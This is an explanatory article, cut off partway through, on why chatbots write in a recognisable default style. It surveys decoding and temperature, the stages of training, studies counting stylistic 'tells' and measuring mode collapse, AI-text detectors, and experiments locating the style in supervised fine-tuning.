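# Why language models default to a recognisable prose style, and whether fine-tuning can remove it

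## How a chatbot comes to write a sentence

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A model's default style is the prose it writes when nobody specifies a style. If someone asks only for an essay or a condolence letter, for example, the chatbot usually answers in smooth, orderly prose that many readers now recognise within a few lines. A tell is a word, phrase or construction that a model uses much more often than people writing on the same subject do.

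Proposed remedies for the default style range from wording the request better to retraining the model on human books. They are hard to judge without knowing roughly how the model picks its words and what text it learned from.

### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe how the model adds one token. The model reads all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder, which is a separate and much simpler procedure, then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats with the longer text, several hundred times for a page of prose.

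The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but very many make sense. A model's style lies in how it distributes probability among the sensible ones, giving some an appreciable chance and others next to none.

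In greedy decoding, the decoder always chooses the most probable token, which gives the same answer every time and often a repetitive one. The alternative is sampling, a weighted draw in which a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. Chatbots usually sample, which is one reason the same question can get differently worded answers.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule as raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and dividing each result by their total so that they add up to one. For example, a model might have to continue "The house at the end of the lane was" with only three possible next words, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

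| Temperature | "old" | "empty" | "burning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The odds of "old" against "burning" start at 6 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they rise to 36 to 1, and at 2 they fall to about 2.4 to 1. Temperature changes how often the decoder picks a lower-ranked word, but it doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the three words. Picking a different word can still change the rest of the text a good deal, because the chosen word becomes part of the model's input for the next word. A story about a burning house soon has little in common with one about an old house.

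### What each stage of training learns from

A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data used at every stage of training for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. These models are small and a year old, but they went through the usual stages in the usual order.

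Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, and training adjusts its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Olmo 3 learned this way from 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

The team used a classifier to score web pages for quality. The classifier's training examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the final mix. The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, which included a good deal of model-written mathematics, model-written questions and answers, and examples of instructions.

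This process produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers often treat the output of base models as a sample of how people write, but that is only roughly true of recent ones.

A base model continues the text it is given, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from the same family of models, answered in two sentences with the name and the dates of his two terms. The difference comes from post-training, the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant.

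Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from pairs of a prompt and a good response. It learns to imitate the responses, so who wrote them affects its style. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe was the basis for ChatGPT's, learned from about 10,000 examples that mostly came from people, according to Lambert. The chat version of Olmo 3 learned from more than two million prompts, and much of what it imitated was written by an earlier chatbot. Its developers replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1.

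In preference tuning, a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Lambert stresses that, unlike in SFT, the training signal applies to the response as a whole and the model also learns what to avoid.

Preference training takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that raters compared.

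The feedback in RLHF does not always come directly from humans. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more and that of a model's verdict at under a cent, and developers have turned to models accordingly. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the team took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, on the assumption that the large one writes better. For other pairs, the team used GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage named RLHF that uses a ready-made reward model and no new human labels. Human taste may still influence the results indirectly.

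The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based check. The language model earns 1 for a right answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one; for code, the check runs a set of tests. Neither check depends on how the answer reads. But of the roughly 172,000 prompts used at this stage to train the chat version of Olmo 3, about 50,000 were general chat, and another language model graded each of those answers between 0 and 1, so judgements about prose can enter here too.

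Large developers also repeat training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the best of its own outputs, and reinforcement learning again. Lambert describes a newer method in which a company trains several specialist models and the final model learns from all of them; Kimi K3 had nine such teachers. This makes it hard to attribute any trait of a commercial chatbot to a single stage. Evidence from an open model that went through each stage once applies only loosely to these chatbots.

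In the Interconnects newsletter essay *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert, who helped to train Olmo 3, attributes the chatty style of current models almost entirely to post-training. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and it needs checking against measurements taken between training stages.

### Marks in one text and sameness across many

People who complain about AI prose often mean two different things: that a single text has recognisable marks, and that many texts are too much alike. Suppose we ask each of two programs three times to write the first sentence of a story about a lighthouse.

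| First program | Second program |
|---|---|
| Marta had inherited not a lighthouse but a silence. | Tom Price climbed the stairs at six and lit the lamp. |
| What the storm took from Idris was not his boat but his certainty. | At six Tom Price climbed the stairs and lit the lamp. |
| The twins did not tend the lamp; they negotiated with it. | Tom Price lit the lamp at six, once he had climbed the stairs. |

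Any one sentence from the first program would make some readers suspect a machine, because each denies something plain to replace it with something grander. But the program's three stories have different characters and head in different directions. A sentence from the second program would go unnoticed in any magazine, and that program's fault appears only when someone compares its three stories.

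Character names in model-written fiction are an example of the second kind. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) is about names that recur in these stories, such as Elara in those by Google's Gemma models and Elias in those by other models. A hero called Elias doesn't prove that a model wrote a particular story, but an editor who receives forty such stories in a month will conclude that models wrote at least some of them.

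Extreme sameness is called mode collapse, which means that a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs when many would be acceptable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure it by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a single word, this is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible words. In the example of the house in the lane, it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 at a temperature of 1, about 0.65 at 0.5 and about 0.37 at 2. Longer texts almost never match exactly, so a measure of similarity replaces exact matching.

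Such a number means little unless it is compared with the same number for people. A model-to-human ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small chat models with people, using answers to large social surveys. Before any further training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming exercises, however, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Mode collapse is common, but it has to be shown for each model and task.

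The result also depends on what counts as similar. The first lighthouse program would score as varied on a measure of content but as monotonous on a measure of sentence patterns, because of its habit of denial. Tells and sameness overlap here, since a tell is a kind of repetition. They are still worth separating, because a model could lose every tell and go on naming its heroes Elias, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

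Sameness is also much easier to miss because quality checks, apart from *PRISM* and similar work on sampling, usually assess one answer at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model can score well on such a check. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a web essay, notes that casual users can miss the sameness too, since they rarely see more than one answer to a request. It also calls temperature useless for models in this state, which is a slight overstatement. If one continuation has 99% of the probability and a single alternative has the rest, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to about 91%. That helps a little, but about ten stories in eleven would still begin the same way.

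### Readers, detectors and stylometry

Researchers use three methods to test whether a change to a model has made its prose more like a person's. The first is to ask human readers whether they think a person or a model wrote a text, or which of two texts they prefer. These are separate questions, because a reader may well prefer the text they think a model wrote.

A detector is software that estimates whether a model generated a text. Many learn from labelled samples of human and model writing and return a score, which does not prove the text's origin.

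Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than chatbots. Scholars use it to tell authors apart by comparing features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. The computer scientist Patrick Juola used it to gather evidence that the crime novelist Robert Galbraith was J. K. Rowling. Given enough text, researchers can use the same features to measure how much a model's writing differs from a particular author's, and how similar a thousand of its stories are to one another.

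## What marks the default style, as measured

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured the grammar of model-written prose. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, all of which date from 2024 and are now old. They collected 12,000 human-written English texts in six genres, ranging from academic writing to film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's continuation with the human author's own, the second passage.

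The prompt asked for a particular style and included a sample of it, so this tests which habits persist despite that guidance rather than the default style itself. The gap would probably be wider without the instruction and sample.

The team counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar from a set that the linguist Douglas Biber devised to compare kinds of English. Present participial clauses were among the most useful for telling models from people. A sentence by GPT-4o has two of them: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors did. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness") 2.1 times as often. Although its prose was dense, it used the passive voice without a named agent only about half as often as people did.

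Meta released Llama 3 both as base models and as instruction-tuned ones, so it can be compared before and after post-training. The base models used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions overused and underused much the same features as GPT-4o, though usually to a lesser degree. Size made little difference, and the 70-billion-weight version was no closer to human grammar than the 8-billion-weight one.

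The vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Both words are unsurprising in a novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that the models also use such words in newspaper and academic prose, where people rarely do. The words that the base models overused most look more like accidents. The smaller Llama 3 base model's most overused word was "Deborah", at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

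*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports similar grammatical differences between essays that people wrote themselves and essays they produced with a model. The essays produced with a model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, as impersonal arguments replaced arguments from personal experience. Even when asked to make minimal edits to an existing essay, models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

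The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) tested the July 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The journalists gave each chatbot summaries of Economist articles, had it write full versions, and compared these with the originals, 1.2 million words in all. The chatbots overused nominalisations and words with Latin endings. They also wrote longer sentences, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. The Economist's own prose is an unusual basis for comparison, although the journalists also checked the results against three American news organisations and a set of popular novels. A model had also written the summaries, so some of the vocabulary may have come from the prompts. Still, the overuse of nominalisations found in the models of 2024 was also present two years later, whereas "delve" had gone and "tapestry" had become rarer.

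### Old tells fade and new ones appear

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) has the largest count of tells and shows how quickly they change. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing agency that sells search optimisation, so Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters': Researchers Identify Thousands of New Tells in AI Writing*, advises some caution about the findings. But Graphite has published the articles and the counts, so anyone can check them.

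The study starts from 10,000 web articles that people wrote before the release of ChatGPT. Nine models each wrote an article on every one of the same topics, producing 90,000 more. All the models received the same fixed prompt. Franzen (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the prompt didn't ask them to imitate human authors or avoid known signs of AI writing. The study therefore measures the default style fairly directly.

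Druck counts a word, a short phrase or a frame as a tell if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human authors and it is common enough for the ratio to be meaningful. A frame is a pattern with gaps of up to three words. For example, Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did. By this definition, the nine models had nearly 13,000 tells between them, but a threshold of five times the human rate would give a much shorter list.

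About 65% of the tells were specific to one family of models. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" 12 times as often as people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro overused formal transitions such as "furthermore", and it used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often as people did. Claude Opus 5 often wrote "single most".

Tells also change between versions of the same model. Druck found about 3,700 in Astra, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of all the tells found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Another example is the word "goblins", which OpenAI's models overused from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

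Six days after the study came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) applied the same method to it on 9,974 of the topics. Opus 5 had used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, which is similar to the human rate, but Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. Astra's rate was already 88% below that of the human articles. An em dash is therefore no longer evidence that one of these models wrote a text, and if anything it is now slight evidence that a person did.

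Other well-known tells have declined too. Druck tracked eleven of them, including formulaic endings, and their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra used words known as tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people did.

The total number of tells has fallen much less. Opus 5.5 still had 2,548, only 4% fewer than the 2,666 of Opus 5. The most extreme was "this matters", at 116 times the human rate, while "why … matters" appeared at 92 times the human rate and "looking ahead the" at 40 times. Some phrases have replaced others since Opus 5. "Can help you" became eight times as common, while "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used often, became 26 times rarer. Franzen reports 3,746 tells for Opus 4, so the total has fallen by about a third since that model.

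Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for certain tells and try to remove them. This guess would explain why the best-known tells have declined most. Developers can only target phrases that someone has noticed, and each new version introduces hundreds of unnoticed ones.

Besides counting tells, Graphite measures the distance from human prose with word-distribution divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two collections of text. To calculate it, one pools all the human articles and works out each word's share of the total, then does the same for all the articles by one model. The divergence is a single number for how much the two lists of shares differ. It is 0 if the lists are identical, and word order doesn't affect it.

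The divergence can change without a similar change in the number of tells. Suppose people use "the" 60 times per thousand words and a model uses it 50 times. The difference affects one word in every hundred, so it adds a good deal to the divergence, but "the" is not a tell because the model uses it almost as often as people do. If the model uses "dependable" 23 times per million words and people use it once, the word is a strong tell, but it adds little to the divergence because the difference affects only 22 words in a million.

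| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 | – |
| Word-distribution divergence | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Mannered-prose score (0 to 100) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 | 6.65 |

The last row shows scores for how often a text uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores on 1,000 of the topics, so they reflect one model's judgement of its own prose and its competitors'. Astra is the closest of the three to human writing on this measure but the furthest from it in word distribution, where its divergence is twice that of Opus 5.5.

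The Economist concluded in July that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update. Graphite's figures on word choice support this for Claude, whose divergence from human articles fell by 19% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but not for OpenAI's models. Astra's divergence is 8% higher than Sol's and also higher than GPT-4.1's. The divergence measures 10,000 articles as a group, so it doesn't show whether a reader would think a person wrote any one of them.

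The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), reported a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put the same 900 questions to different models. Claude Fable 5.1 used 6.4 em dashes per answer, while its successor, Fable 5.2, used about one per twenty answers. Shorter answers explain little of this drop, since the 43% fall in average length would still have left more than three dashes per answer. Yet when the two versions were compared for natural expression, Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of only 25%. Using fewer dashes was not enough to make the prose seem natural, but it need not have caused the low score, because the new version also packed less information into its answers.

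### The same answer again and again

Researchers measure sameness across texts by comparing whole answers, often using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a product description. For the main results, 25 models each answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers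 from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Some matched word for word. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two models are closely related, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, also shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

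Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the threshold of 0.8. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, which makes them more similar even if their ideas differ. Comparing them with answers to unrelated requests therefore makes almost any writer look repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they should be compared with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief.

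They made this comparison in two ways, using answers from 43 of the original models. In the first, a language model read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and labelled the main idea of each answer. In the second, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% had a similarity above 0.8 by the first method and 32% by the second. So a similarity of 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers say the same thing.

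This correction reduces the sameness but doesn't eliminate it. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues plotted models' metaphors for time in two dimensions and saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compares time to, weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the answers from the original models and the river for 90.2%, so in this case the correction makes the answers look even more uniform. The river's share was 80.5% in answers from 15 newer models. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which makes time a poor example of models in general.

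Neither paper has data on how many people would have chosen the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small sample of paid online volunteers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares short fiction by models and humans. The researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to prompts. For each prompt, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied from the other. Ten models each wrote two stories for every prompt.

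For each triplet, a judge read a reference story and two candidates and decided which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. People judged 100 triplets twice and agreed with each other 86% of the time. For the full set of 53,240 triplets, the researchers had GPT-5 reduce each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the embeddings of these. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time.

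The main measure is how often a story is closer to a second story from the same source than to a story from another source. If origin made no difference, the figure would be 50%. It was between 80% and 90% for nearly all the larger models, with Kimi K2.5 lower at 73.9%. For people it was 30.8%, meaning that a human story was usually closer to some model's story than to another human story on the same prompt.

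Simple geometry can produce this seemingly paradoxical result. If the human stories are points around the edge of a circle and the models' stories are a cluster at its centre, any point on the edge is nearer to the centre than to a randomly chosen second point on the edge two times out of three. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their result in much the same way, suggesting that leading models write an average story that resembles many human ones, without the differences found between human authors.

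The human figure depends heavily on which models write the competing stories. It fell to 6.8% when the only competitors were four leading models and only GPT-5's most confident verdicts were counted. It rose to 50% against three versions of the small Olmo 3 7B, because their stories were completely unlike human ones.

The comparison sets two stories by one model against two by different people, and a single Reddit author might repeat himself too. But stories by different models also resembled each other. When the reference was a model's story and the candidates were a human story and one by a different model, the human judges chose the other model's story 91% of the time. In the full set, a human story won against a model's for only 9.2% to 16.8% of model-written references. Comparisons that don't rely on embeddings point in the same direction. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105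 models gave more concentrated one-word answers than people in 18 of 20 categories.

### One style or several

There are several AI styles, and they are closely related. The main evidence that they are separate is how easily software tells the models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Even among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, its accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the differences survived when the researchers had the texts rephrased, translated or summarised, so they don't lie only in favourite words.

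Some models depart from human usage in opposite directions. Reinhart and colleagues found that both GPT-4o models joined clauses with conjunctions less often than people did, but used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often. All the Llama 3 models did the reverse. Making the text more human on these two features would therefore require opposite edits for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Models resemble one another most in grammar, manner and plot. All four instruction-tuned models in Reinhart and colleagues' study overused participial clauses and nominalisations, even though two different companies had trained them. A classifier that used grammar to attribute each passage to people or to one of the six models labelled only 4.2% of the model-written passages as human. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) scored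 leading models on 144 personality traits and found that all of them came across as systematic, methodical and analytical.

Human readers seem to notice the resemblance more than the differences. In the five-way classifier study, the researchers also tried to tell the chatbots apart by eye. When choosing between two, they were right 60% to 70% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

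## Which stage of training brings the style in

A base model and the assistant made from it share their pretraining, so any difference in how they write must come from either post-training or the different ways they are given instructions. Reinhart and colleagues' grammar counts for Llama 3 suggested that post-training was the cause. Researchers have since compared more kinds of text, looked inside the models, and tested checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a few developers publish after each stage of training.

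### Base models and assistants with the same opening

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 500 human texts, 100 each of scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, student essays and news articles. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue each text from its first 75 to 100 tokens, then compared the results with the human continuation. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human one's length and screened out base-model output that had degenerated into nonsense.

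The team's first measure is how much of a continuation already exists word for word in a reference collection of about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all of it from before 2023. For every word in the continuation, they found the longest run starting there that also occurs in the collection, then averaged the lengths of these runs. In news articles, the average was 11.7 words for the journalists, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the post-trained models. The order was the same in all five kinds of text, although the two kinds of model were close in opinion pieces, at 5.1 and 4.8.

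The human figures are inflated because the collection includes some of the human texts' sources. The comparison between the two kinds of model is fairer, but a longer run still doesn't indicate better writing, because a model can produce one by repeating a memorised passage.

Detectors separated post-trained models from base models far more sharply. Pangram, the most accurate of seven detectors in the team's own test, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-generated but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Language models wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors must be responding largely to something that post-training adds.

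*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2026) found the same gap with shorter openings. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B each continued a single sentence, and the detectors scored only the text the model added. When a person had written the opening sentence, the base version of Llama 3 received an average probability of human authorship of 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram. The instruction-tuned version received 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar when a model had written the opening sentence, so imitating a human-written opening is not the only reason base models look human to the detectors.

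Both studies compare models that normally receive different kinds of prompt, which is a serious confound. In the study by Anand and colleagues, the base model received the raw opening, sometimes under a line such as "The following is a short story", and continued it. The post-trained model received a request inside its chat template, the fixed markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. The request gave the topic and included an instruction to start with the opening words of the human text. The base model was therefore continuing a document while the post-trained model was answering a user, and the same weights might well write differently in those two situations.

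To check whether the chat template caused the difference, Anand and colleagues also gave the raw text to three post-trained models. The detection rate was still higher than for the corresponding base models, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. With the usual prompts, the average gap with Pangram was 89 points. The chat template may therefore explain little of the difference for Gemma and much of it for Qwen. Raw text isn't a neutral test either, because the post-trained models wrote worse when given it.

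### Removing the difference inside the model

Comparing outputs doesn't show what post-training has changed inside a model. Anand and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, this time on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. For each token, every layer passes a list of these numbers, usually thousands, to the next layer.

1. The base model and the post-trained model each continued the same 25 openings, five from each kind of text. At every layer, the team averaged the lists over all the tokens that a model wrote. This gave one average list per layer for each model.
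2. They subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's and scaled the result to a length of 1. The resulting list, v, is a direction, which points from the typical state of the base model towards the typical state of the assistant.
3. They had the post-trained model write again and removed that direction from its activations at every token. If x is the list at some point in the network, the new list is x′ = x − (x · v)v, where x · v measures how far x extends in the direction v. With lists of only two numbers, if x is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), then x′ is (3, 0). Whatever lies at right angles to v stays as it was.
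4. They tried the direction from each layer in turn, chose the one that gave the lowest Pangram rate on the 25 openings, and tested it on 500 new ones.

Removing the direction tests whether it causes the recognisable style. The style should weaken if it depends on the direction, but change little if the two only happen to occur together.

Removing the direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points in seven of the eleven models in the results table: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and all the Qwen2.5 models except the smallest. Gemma's rate fell from 100% to 2% with no change to its weights. Removing any direction might disturb a model's prose, so the team repeated the experiment on four models with random directions. The best of five random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points, compared with 70 to 99 points for the original direction.

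The Pangram figures are the most favourable because the team used Pangram to choose the direction. In a smaller test with Llama, Pangram flagged 30% of the texts after the removal, but another detector, ImBD, still flagged 81%. Removing one direction evidently removes much of what Pangram detects, but only part of what makes the text recognisable as a model's.

The removed component also carries some of the model's competence. Without it, the models wrote more plainly, with fewer rhetorical flourishes and less formatting, but one of the paper's examples, a Llama essay on Chinese culture, became ungrammatical. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored texts from 1 to 5, rated the altered models about three quarters of a point lower on both fluency and relevance. The removal had hardly worked on two of the five models in that comparison, so the drop may be larger for the other three. Removing only a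 quarter of the component still lowered the detection rate considerably, while doubling the usual strength of the removal did the most damage to fluency and relevance.

The removal hardly worked on two of the models, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Pangram had flagged 99.0% and 95.6% of their texts, and the removal lowered these rates by only 6.0 and 5.8 points. A third detector, Binoculars, flagged more of their texts than before. Tülu 3 8B has the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its prose was just as recognisable. Yet a single subtraction removed most of what Pangram detects in the model Meta post-trained, but not in the one the Allen Institute post-trained, so the style isn't always concentrated in one place.

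Anand and colleagues repeated the removal of the direction on intermediate checkpoints of these two models and concluded that SFT generally leaves the strongest signature. For Tülu after SFT, the removal lowered Pangram's detection rate by 36 to 59 points in four of the five kinds of text. After DPO, it lowered the rate by at most 12 points. The OLMo results don't support the conclusion, since the removal after SFT raised the detection rate in four of the five. The Tülu figures are also ambiguous, because they measure how much of the style one subtraction can remove, and DPO may have made the style harder to remove without weakening it. Comparing what the checkpoints write is a better way to find out when the style appears.

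### Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning

One early explanation for the style was RLHF. Parikh credits the earliest account of mode collapse in RLHF-tuned models to a researcher who writes as Janus. In 2022 Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked for a random number up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, whereas text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Janus attributed this to RLHF, which most people assumed OpenAI had used to train text-davinci-002.

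Janus soon published a correction: the collapse was real, but it had happened without reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. Raters still influenced the model by selecting examples, so even this case doesn't cleanly separate the effects of imitation and preference.

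Later research nevertheless gave reasons to suspect preference tuning. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues as showing that RLHF reduces the variety of outputs compared with SFT. According to Parikh, Liu's 2026 paper on an "alignment tax" (what a model loses when it is turned into an assistant) traced the sameness of a single model's answers to preference optimisation.

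Parikh's own measurements point to the earlier stage. *The One-Word Census* asks models for one word from a category, such as a tree or a tool, and compares the answers with those of 105 models. Each model's score, called surprisal, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match its own. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2 bits, so a low score means that a model gives common answers. "Oak" makes up 95% of all answers for a tree.

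Parikh sent each of the 96 requests 20 times to checkpoints from three open series of models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, then to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model's typical answer was about eleven times as common among the other models as it was before. SFT also produced the largest drop in OLMo 3 7B, from 5.82 to 3.74 bits, and in Tülu 3 8B, from 8.69 to 5.62. In Tülu, the later stages moved the answers slightly away from the consensus.

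Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found something similar in longer answers. They gave the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 series after each post-training stage. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The requests with the most similar answers after SFT were almost the same ones as at the end of training. The study did not test the base models, so it does not show how much of the similarity SFT added.

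*Narrative Flattening* comes closer to measuring the default style than the one-word answers, which have no prose style, or the similarity scores, which mostly concern content. Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that writers produced from workshop prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-weight OLMo model write five continuations from each point. They used the author's own ending as the human comparison.

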